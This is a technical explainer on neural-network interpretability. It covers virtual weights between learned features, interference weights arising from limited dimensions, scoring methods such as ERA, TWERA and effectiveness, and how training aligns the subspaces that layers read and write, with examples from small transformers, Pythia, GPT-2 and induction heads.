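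Each unit is a feature. Its encoder vector e, a row of W_enc, is the direction it reads. Its decoder vector d, a column of W_dec, is what it writes to the stream when its activation is 1.

If feature i has activation zᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream. A feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ, so feature i changes its input by

zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The virtual weight Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ·eⱼ is the same on every text, and only zᵢ varies. It equals the composite BA when A has a single column and B a single row. Unlike the composition score, it can be negative, in which case the earlier feature suppresses the later one.

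A feature can also affect a later one through an attention head. The weight is then eⱼᵀW_OV dᵢ, and the head multiplies it by the attention it gives to the token where feature i is active. Replacing dᵢ with a token's embedding gives the direct effect of that token on feature j. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

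The size of a virtual weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale for each feature. If we double a feature's encoder vector and bias and halve its decoder vector, the transcoder's output stays the same, but the feature's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve.

### Pairs of features in an attention score

An attention score depends on two tokens, so each of its weights belongs to a pair of features, one at each token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both stream vectors as sums of features from a sparse autoencoder and multiply out the score:

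xᵀW_QK y = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀW_QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here zᵢ is the activation of a feature at the receiving token, and z′ⱼ is the activation of a feature at the token it might attend to. Only the bracketed expression comes from the weights alone. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position, this expression also depends on the distance between the tokens.

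They applied this to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The heads that attend back to "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to the names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". This required editing roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the loss.

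In a similar text about an Aunt Mary Sue, two pairs of features contributed separately. The "Mary" feature at the receiving token matched the "token after Mary" feature, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other, while the cross terms were weak. A single pair of singular directions could not produce this pattern.

A large term doesn't guarantee that a token receives much attention, since the softmax compares each token's score with the scores of all the others. Some terms matter because they keep attention away from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find them.

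### Too many weights for too few dimensions

Suppose 4,096 features write to a stream of 256 dimensions, and 4,096 later units read from it. There are 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, or 16.8 million. They form the product of a 4,096 by 256 matrix and a 256 by 4,096 matrix, so the table of weights has rank at most 256. A table of this size and rank has

256 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 256) = 2.03 million

free parameters, about one for every eight weights. Training therefore can't set the weights independently, and changing one usually changes many others.

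We can calculate how much unwanted weight the rank limit forces on the model in a simple case. Suppose each feature should affect only its own target, with weight 1, and all other weights should be 0. The table of weights would then be the identity matrix, which has rank 4,096. For a matrix of rank at most 256, the sum of the diagonal can't exceed √256 times the Frobenius norm. If every diagonal weight is 1, the diagonal sums to 4,096, so the Frobenius norm is at least 4,096/16 = 256, and the sum of the squared weights is at least 256² = 65,536. The wanted weights contribute 4,096 of this, so the unwanted ones must contribute at least 61,440, fifteen times as much, however training arranges the vectors.

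If that were spread evenly, each unwanted weight would be about 0.06, which would be easy to ignore next to a wanted weight of 1. But with random vectors of length one, the largest of a feature's 4,095 unwanted weights would typically be about 0.23, which would rank above a real connection with a weight of 0.2.

These weights do little harm to the model's performance because most of them rarely have any effect. A weight has no effect on tokens where its source feature is inactive. If two features are never active together, the weight between them doesn't increase the loss, so there is little training pressure to reduce it.

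### Weighting each link by how often it is used

The obvious correction is to check which features are active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe two ways to do this. The first is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(zⱼ > 0) zᵢ] Vᵢⱼ

The indicator 1(zⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target feature is active and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the average contribution of feature i on tokens where it has something to contribute to. The second is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

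TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[zⱼ]) Vᵢⱼ

TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often harder to interpret. Dividing by E[zⱼ] stops common targets from outranking rare ones just because they are common. The covariance weighting of whole matrices used only the inputs to A, but both of these formulas also use the target's activity.

In the following example, the target is active on 1 per cent of tokens, always with strength 1.

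| Source feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 1 on half of the target's tokens | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Strength 30 on all of the target's tokens | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Switches the target off whenever it is active | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores correctly discard the first source, but they rank the third above the second, although the third's weight is fifty times smaller, and they miss the fourth completely. Ameisen and colleagues report that TWERA has both problems in practice, giving high scores to some extremely small virtual weights and handling inhibition poorly.

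They used these scores on an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. The virtual weight from feature i to feature j is the dot product of eⱼ with the sum of the decoder vectors that feature i writes before feature j reads. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to apparently unrelated features. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept seemingly related features near the top, including one for ultimate frisbee.

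A check of 1,000 features and all their links on about 150 million tokens found that, even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This doesn't prove that the links are useless, since the sample might not contain text that activates both features. Large negative weights are even harder to judge, because the weight itself may be what keeps the two features from being active together.

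### A toy model with a known answer

In a small artificial model we know which weights training was supposed to learn. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained one to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 per cent of the time:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, which would ideally be the identity matrix. In two training runs from different random starts, the weights joining each feature to itself were clearly positive, while the weights joining different features in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

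In the first model, the real weights were also the large ones. In a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn, the real and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so a size cutoff could not separate them. A third model had two groups of features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative, as expected if training does not constrain unused weights.

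Olah and colleagues give two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if the model had enough dimensions. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't make the model worse. A weight can be partly interference under the first definition but not under the second.

They used the second definition to test four methods for picking out real weights with little compute: raw size, expected attribution, target-weighted expected attribution, and how often the weight has any effect. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the reduction in loss the selected weights account for than when they measured how many real weights each method finds. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat all of it with low confidence.

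### Expanding a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the second definition to a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation and no biases, so multiplying out the matrices gives each path exactly. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for the MLP layer.

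They then wrote out every virtual weight. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in all. The outputs are the 4,096 logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. In the table, E contains the token and position embeddings, and W_U is the unembedding.

| Family | Product of matrices | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | W_U E | 21.0 million |
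| Inputs to features | W_enc E | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Attention scores, four heads | Eᵀ W_QK E | 104.9 million |
| Inputs to logits through four heads | W_U W_OV E | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features through four heads | W_enc W_OV E | 83.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the original number of parameters. The expanded model computes the same function as the transformer once the transcoder's error is added back.

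### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of amounts that the weight adds to the 4,096 logits, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts under the model's output probabilities p. Variance is suitable because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The formula is a second-order estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight.

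A weight w into a single logit j adds sw to it, where s is the activation of the source. The formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

If w is 2 and s is 1, the effectiveness is 0.5 when the model gives token j a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0002 when that probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the other paths have made its target very unlikely.

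The influence of a weight into a feature is tested by recomputing the feature's activation without that weight. This catches weights that had kept the feature inactive, which ERA and TWERA would miss.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when we remove the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token t, so for a weight into logit j

helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j = t)]

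The first term comes from the other tokens gaining probability when logit j falls. The second applies only when j is the correct token, so a positive weight towards a token that is never correct can only raise the loss. With w = 2, s = 1 and pⱼ = 0.5, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.57 when j is wrong and raises it by 1.43 when j is correct, so the weight helps on average if j is correct more than 28 per cent of the time.

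Helpfulness is the more direct test, but it takes a lot of computation. The same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect stabilizes only over a large amount of text. The researchers computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights on 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness mainly for samples and selected examples.

### The largest weight from "IN"

In one of their examples, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct path from the input ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first, but "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

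The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful whenever it has an effect, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN" because the other paths outweigh it. Ranking by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top places and puts "T" first and "E" second, and the leading continuations are all in capitals.

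The example is persuasive because it involves only tokens and logits, with no transcoder. In the earlier studies, a strange link could always be due to a badly learned feature.

Effectiveness doesn't always separate the two kinds of weight cleanly. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranks these lower, but some of the most harmful weights stay mixed with helpful ones.

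Another feature is active almost only on line breaks in computer code. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the feature doesn't track position, because the position weights on the direct path nearly cancel those on the attention path. Attention supplies most of the signal, for line breaks and other whitespace alike. Large negative weights from the other whitespace tokens, which the effectiveness measure identified, keep the feature off at those tokens.

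### How many of the weights matter

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families and measured their helpfulness on a billion tokens. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of raw sizes, but the most effective weights were all helpful. Those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mixture, and the least effective made almost no difference to the loss. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

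Next, they removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training. The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the intact model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing every token with equal probability. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level of pruning than removing weights by effectiveness. But removing 99 per cent of the weights by effectiveness, which left about as many as the original model has parameters, still hurt performance badly.

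Removing 85 per cent of the weights still leaves about 50 million, far too many to read. A better score probably wouldn't shrink this number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though most helped only slightly. The most helpful 2.4 per cent of the sample provided 90 per cent of the total benefit, but it took the most helpful 13.6 per cent to reach 99 per cent. The total harm from the harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from the helpful ones.

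The researchers suspect that the choice of units is the main obstacle. If the model treats whole groups of tokens alike, such as all the tokens of one language, describing it by group might take far fewer weights. They also acknowledge that some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and that the heads probably do too. Their scores can't easily be applied to the largest models. Removing a single virtual weight also has no equivalent in the original transformer, because changing any stored parameter alters many virtual weights.

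The amount of interference the experiment found may depend on how long the model was trained and what text was used. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. Whether a weight helps also depends on the text, and one that is harmless on the training data could still cause errors on unusual input. Some researchers suspect that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Someone studying adversarial examples would also need to explain the weight from "IN" to "utions".

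### When the raw weights can be read

Large raw weights sometimes do show real influence. One feature in the one-layer model is active on Chinese text, and its largest weights point to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of by raw size barely changes the list.

Dunefsky and colleagues also had success with raw weights in GPT-2 small. They studied a task in which a text gives a war's starting year as, say, 1737 and its final year as "17" followed by a gap, which the model should fill with a number above 37. They chose the layer 10 transcoder features that varied most across 100 such prompts, then ranked features from the first MLP layer by their virtual weights to the chosen features through a layer 9 head known to take part in the task. The top-ranked features had two-digit numbers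 among the tokens that activate them most. This is unlikely to be luck, because only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

They also tried to work out what randomly chosen features do without reading any text that activates them. For one feature, the links led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations, and reading the texts confirmed this. They used activations on the hidden texts to decide which links to follow, so this did not test weights alone.

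Ameisen and colleagues got readable results for addition by first discarding every feature that was active on fewer than 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. In this case and the one about years, researchers used data to narrow down the features, and the raw weights were then enough to show how those features connect.

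The public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B let us skip that step and tabulate virtual weights without running the model. With 16,384 features on each side, every head in layer 13 has about 268 million weights between features through its OV matrix, and the same number for its attention scores. Some of the largest OV weights look reasonable, such as one from a feature for scientific research to one for past participles and completed actions. Others are baffling, such as the two largest in one head, which both start from a feature for the word "little". One promotes mathematical equations and the other suppresses prepositions.

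The attention tables also contain groups of four related weights. In one head, a feature for conditional phrases and a feature for technical terms each have a positive weight with themselves (0.33 and 0.32) and a negative weight with each other (−0.33 and −0.32). A single pair of singular directions would produce this pattern if the two features had opposite signs along each direction, so the four weights may reflect one link in the head.

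These tables are weak evidence about what Gemma does. The calculation leaves out the effect of token positions and the MLP layer between the two sets of features. Another language model wrote the feature descriptions, and many of them are poor. With so many weights to choose from, some of the largest would look sensible by chance. Finding out which weights the model uses would require removing them and measuring the change in its predictions, as in the one-layer model.

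## Why would training make layers line up?

Some large weights between features are by-products of crowding, but training can also line up two layers systematically. We can derive exactly how this happens in a network of two linear layers. Several of the derivation's assumptions don't hold for transformers, so we have to measure whether their layers line up too.

### Two linear layers

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by A and then by B, so that its output is BAx. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of BA. The chain rule gives a gradient of BᵀG for A and GAᵀ for B. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

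dA/dt = −BᵀG  and  dB/dt = −GAᵀ

Each change to A adds output only in B's read subspace, and each change to B adds sensitivity only in A's write subspace. To see how closely the directions end up matching, we can work out how AAᵀ and BᵀB change:

d(AAᵀ)/dt = −BᵀGAᵀ − AGᵀB

d(BᵀB)/dt = −AGᵀB − BᵀGAᵀ

The right-hand sides are equal, so the difference between the two matrices never changes during training:

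D = AAᵀ − BᵀB = constant

The eigenvectors of AAᵀ are A's output directions, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. BᵀB gives the same information about B's input directions. If all the weights start near zero, the difference D between these two matrices also starts near zero and stays there, however large the weights become. AAᵀ and BᵀB are then almost equal, so A's output directions match B's input directions and have the same singular values. The composition score is therefore the highest those singular values allow.

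How closely the layers line up depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. Suppose A writes along a single vector a and B reads along a single vector b, so that the network multiplies its input by b·a. Let a and b start perpendicular, each with length s, and train until b·a = 1. Gradient flow lengthens a + b and shortens a − b by the same factor, and the final angle between a and b has a tangent of s².

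| Starting length s | Final angle | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 76° | 0.24 |

All four networks compute the same function. Long vectors only need to turn slightly to reach the target, so they stay far apart.

Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights, removes this dependence on the start. It adds −λA to the first equation and −λB to the second, where λ sets how fast the weights shrink. The loss terms still cancel, which leaves

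dD/dt = −2λD,  so  D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0)

The imbalance halves every 0.35/λ units of time. Even the network with s = 2 eventually lines up, if λ is small enough for the loss to keep the weights from shrinking to zero.

### Deep linear classifiers

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that neighbouring layers line up in linear networks of any depth, under these assumptions:

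- The network has a single output and separates two classes that some linear boundary can separate without error.
- The loss is continuously differentiable, falls steadily towards zero as the score for the correct class rises, and has no upper limit. The logistic loss is an example.
- Training starts at a point where the gradient isn't zero and the loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

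Gradient flow then drives the loss to zero, every layer's norm grows without limit, and each layer approaches a rank-one matrix. The strongest output direction uₖ of each layer also converges, up to sign, to the strongest input direction vₖ₊₁ of the next layer, so the composition score between neighbouring layers tends to 1.

The proof uses the same conserved difference. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the initial imbalance becomes negligible beside them. At any point in training,

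(vₖ₊₁·uₖ)² ≥ 1 − c / ‖Wₖ₊₁‖₂²

where c depends only on the initial weights. If c is 1 and the spectral norm of layer k + 1 has grown to 10, the squared cosine is at least 0.99. The layers approach rank one because the last layer has a single output, and the balance between neighbours carries that limit back through the network. A classifier with ten outputs could keep up to ten directions.

Alignment also makes linear networks easier to analyse, because the product of all the layers reduces to a product of diagonal matrices between two rotations. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to find a learning rate at which gradient descent on the squared loss converges steadily to a global minimum.

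Ji and Telgarsky also looked at AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier. In its last three layers, the ratio of the spectral norm to the Frobenius norm was far above the lowest possible value. They describe this as a reduced form of alignment, but the ratio only measures how much each layer concentrates its strength in a few directions, not whether those directions match the next layer's.

### What carries over to transformers

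In a transformer, A and B share the residual stream with other layers. If another layer adds c to the stream, B receives Ax + c, and B's gradient gains a term that depends on c, with no matching term in A's gradient. Other layers that read A's output add to A's gradient but not to B's. AAᵀ − BᵀB is therefore no longer constant during training.

A weaker law survives if the model has no normalisation. In such a model, we can multiply every write matrix by an invertible T and every read matrix by T⁻¹ without changing the output. Because the loss stays the same under every such change, the gradients must satisfy an equation that keeps the following difference constant under gradient flow:

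Σ WWᵀ (over all write matrices) − Σ WᵀW (over all read matrices)

The sums include the embedding and the unembedding. Activation functions make no difference, because they act inside the layers and not on the stream. If the weights start small, the directions that layers write strongly in total are therefore the ones that layers read strongly in total. However, a particular pair of layers need not line up. If one layer writes e₁, another writes e₂, one later layer reads e₁ and another reads e₂, the totals balance, but two of the four pairs have a composition score of zero.

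Even this law doesn't hold exactly in language models. Layer normalisation rules out most choices of T. Most language models are also trained with some form of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the terms no longer cancel.

### Alignment in networks that grok

A small transformer trained on modular arithmetic comes closer to these assumptions. Such networks can grok, meaning they memorise their training examples quickly but start answering new ones correctly only much later. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97. All memorised the training set within 250 steps, and those that grokked did so after 6,500 to 21,000 steps.

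The models have a 128-dimensional stream, no normalisation and no biases. For each matrix that reads or writes the stream, Mehendale and Chopra took the subspace spanned by its 11 strongest directions on the stream side. They computed the mean cosine of the principal angles between pairs of these subspaces.

| Pair | Grokked (14 runs) | Never grokked (7 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention write, MLP read | 0.923 | 0.839 to 0.947 |
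| MLP write, unembedding read | 0.885 | not reported |
| MLP read, MLP write | 0.330 | 0.218 to 0.271 |
| Random subspaces | 0.248 | 0.248 |

The values for the runs that never grokked are averages for each weight-decay setting. In the grokked runs, the mean cosine is 0.923. If attention wrote equally strongly along its 11 directions, at least 85 per cent of its squared output would therefore lie in the MLP's read subspace, compared with 8.6 per cent by chance. The MLP's own read and write subspaces overlap only a little more than random ones, which makes sense because the MLP never reads its own output.

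Attention-to-MLP alignment is about as high in networks that only memorised as in networks that grokked, so it isn't a sign of grokking. The comparison doesn't cover the MLP-to-unembedding link.

The task helps explain why this pair lines up so well. The model answers at the last token, which is always an equals sign, so all the information about the two numbers has to arrive through attention. The MLP therefore has only one source of varying input, much as in the two-layer linear network. This is true whether the model memorises or generalises.

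Weight decay may also contribute. In the runs that never grokked, the mean cosine rose from 0.839 to 0.918 and 0.947 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and 1.0. At 0.1, about 8 per cent of the size of the random starting weights would remain at the end of training, while at 1.0 almost none would. The trend fits the linear theory, but it could be chance, because the averages come from three, three and one runs respectively.

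### Reading and writing while a language model trains

The chain rule constrains any matrix in a similar way, even in a nonlinear network. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. The updates to a read matrix therefore follow the directions of its inputs, and the updates to a write matrix follow the gradients from later layers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured both effects in language models.

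For the write matrices, the measure was the share of squared write strength along the 50 directions that the unembedding reads most strongly. Pythia-410M has a 1,024-dimensional stream, so the share expected by chance is 50/1,024, or 4.9 per cent. The measured share was at chance at step 16 and 1.05 times chance at step 256. It rose to 2.52 times chance at step 1,000, then fell to 1.30 times chance by the end of training at step 143,000.

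The gradients reaching the write matrices began to align with the unembedding's 50 directions before the weights did. Their overlap with those directions, measured as a mean squared cosine, was already 0.078 at step 256, against a chance level of 0.049. It peaked at 0.242 at step 1,000, the same step at which the weights' overlap peaked. We would expect this order if the gradients cause the weights to align.

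The later decline fits less well with the idea that training steadily lines layers up. OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B, two other open language models, show the same rise and decline. In OLMo-2-1B, the share ended at 1.03 times chance, so its write matrices as a whole hardly favour the directions that the unembedding reads most strongly. This may be because most layers write mainly to directions that other layers read.

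For the read matrices, Ruscio and Thompson measured the share of gradients and optimiser steps that lay along the 50 directions in which each layer's inputs vary most. In short training runs on Pythia-410M, this share was 7.6 to 10 times what chance would give for the raw gradients of the query and key matrices, but only 3.1 to 5.9 times for Adam's steps. Adam therefore removed around half of the concentration that plain gradient descent would have passed on to the weights.

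They also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in 14 pairs. On average, the share of the change to query and key matrices that lay along the main input directions was 2.08 times what chance would give. For write matrices, the share along the unembedding's main directions was only 1.10 times chance. Fine-tuning seems to do little to line up what layers write with what the unembedding reads.

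### From early layers to late ones

Alignment with the unembedding also varies with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and studied its individual neurons and attention channels. In the early and middle layers, the vectors these components write are no closer to any token's direction than random vectors are. An average over all layers can therefore hide a strong match in the late layers.

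Later layers also change what early layers write. A vector written before the second layer kept about 10% of its direction at the unembedding, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to 80%. The product of the unembedding and an early layer's write matrix is therefore a poor guide to what reaches the unembedding from that layer.

A later layer may still read a vector that matches the unembedding poorly. Oskin compared what middle-layer units write with what the later units they feed respond to, describing both in terms of tokens. When Oskin described the writing unit using the unembedding and the reading unit using the later layer's own inputs, the correlation was −0.02. Using the later layer's inputs for both raised it to 0.28, and real links beat random ones of similar size in 76 per cent of cases.

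### How induction heads form

An induction head's keys must read what a previous-token head wrote, so we know what the link between the two layers has to do. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* follows this link through the training of a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, on sequences in which a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice. The test sequences had longer segments and different token frequencies, so the model could succeed on them only by learning to copy in general.

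The matching score, measured at several points in training, compares the subspace spanned by the 10 strongest output directions of the first head's OV matrix with the one spanned by the 10 strongest input directions of the second head's QK matrix. It is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces. The score stayed near its initial random level at first, then jumped around step 2,000, just as the model began to copy correctly on the new sequences.

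The chance level for this score is high. In the model's 64-dimensional stream, the best-matched directions of two random 10-dimensional subspaces have a cosine of about 0.67. The root-mean-square cosine over all ten angles, which is about 0.40 by chance, gave similar results, so the jump doesn't depend on a single pair of directions.

At the same time, the diagonal entries of the composite BA became large compared with the rest, as expected if the second head responds when the current token matches the one the first head copied. This pattern is better evidence of an induction mechanism than overlap alone, because it depends on the sign of BA as well as its size.

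When the repeated segments came from a small fixed set, the model could memorise them and didn't learn to copy in general. With a set of 100 segments, the matching measures developed very differently than in the model that learned to copy. But in the arithmetic task, the layers of memorising networks lined up as well as those of networks that grokked. This difference makes sense because general copying requires the second head to compare tokens through the first head's output, while any solution to the arithmetic task has to pass information from attention to the MLP.

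The researchers then looked for the same link in ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma2-9B. They propose that previous-token heads write into one common subspace, which they call a bridge, and that induction heads in several layers read from it.

Swapping QK matrices among the induction heads only slightly lowered the probability of the correct next token in repeated text, but replacing them with QK matrices from random heads lowered it much more. The induction heads' QK matrices are therefore roughly interchangeable, which would be surprising if each one read from a separate subspace.

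They also estimated the bridge from the strongest input directions of the induction heads' QK matrices, keeping 50 dimensions in GPT-2 small and about 5 per cent of the stream's dimensions in larger models. They then edited the keys of the quarter of all heads that behaved most like induction heads. Restricting these keys to the bridge reduced accuracy only mildly, while removing the bridge from them reduced it a lot. The mild loss is more informative, because removing the directions a head reads most strongly would probably disrupt it whatever those directions carried.

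A 50-dimensional bridge is also consistent with the results from single components. Merullo and colleagues found no single direction linking previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 in GPT-2 small, where both heads share the bridge.

### Shared directions and their purpose

When two layers come to share directions during training, the later one can respond to what the earlier one writes, but this doesn't show what the shared directions are for, or even that the two layers work together. For example, the heads selected in GPT-2 small include a previous-token head in layer 9 and several induction heads in layer 5. If they all use the same directions, they will score as well matched, even though layer 5 comes before layer 9 and can't read its output.

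Layers can also come to share directions for reasons that have little to do with a specific function. Ruscio and Thompson recomputed the gradients of the query and key matrices after shuffling which token's input was paired with which token's δ. This destroys the relation between what a token contains and how the model should change in response to it. The share of the gradient along the main input directions hardly changed, from 10.0 to 9.8 times chance in one training setting and from 7.6 to 7.9 in two others. A read matrix can therefore turn towards a direction simply because its inputs vary a lot along it.

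Ruscio and Thompson also tested what some strongly read directions do. In Pythia-410M, they combined the unembedding directions of 30 target words into one direction and halved everything the attention and MLP layers write along it. This lowered the log-probability of the target words by about 4 nats, while random edits of the same size lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03.

They then split the combined direction into the part inside the unembedding's 50 strongest directions and the part outside them. Weakening the inside part lowered the targets' log-probability by 3.0 to 3.6 nats, but it also roughly doubled or tripled the model's perplexity on unrelated text. Weakening the outside part lowered the targets' log-probability by 1.3 to 1.5 nats, with no measurable effect on other text. The directions that the unembedding reads most strongly therefore carried much more than the target words, and weakening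 the part outside them was more selective.
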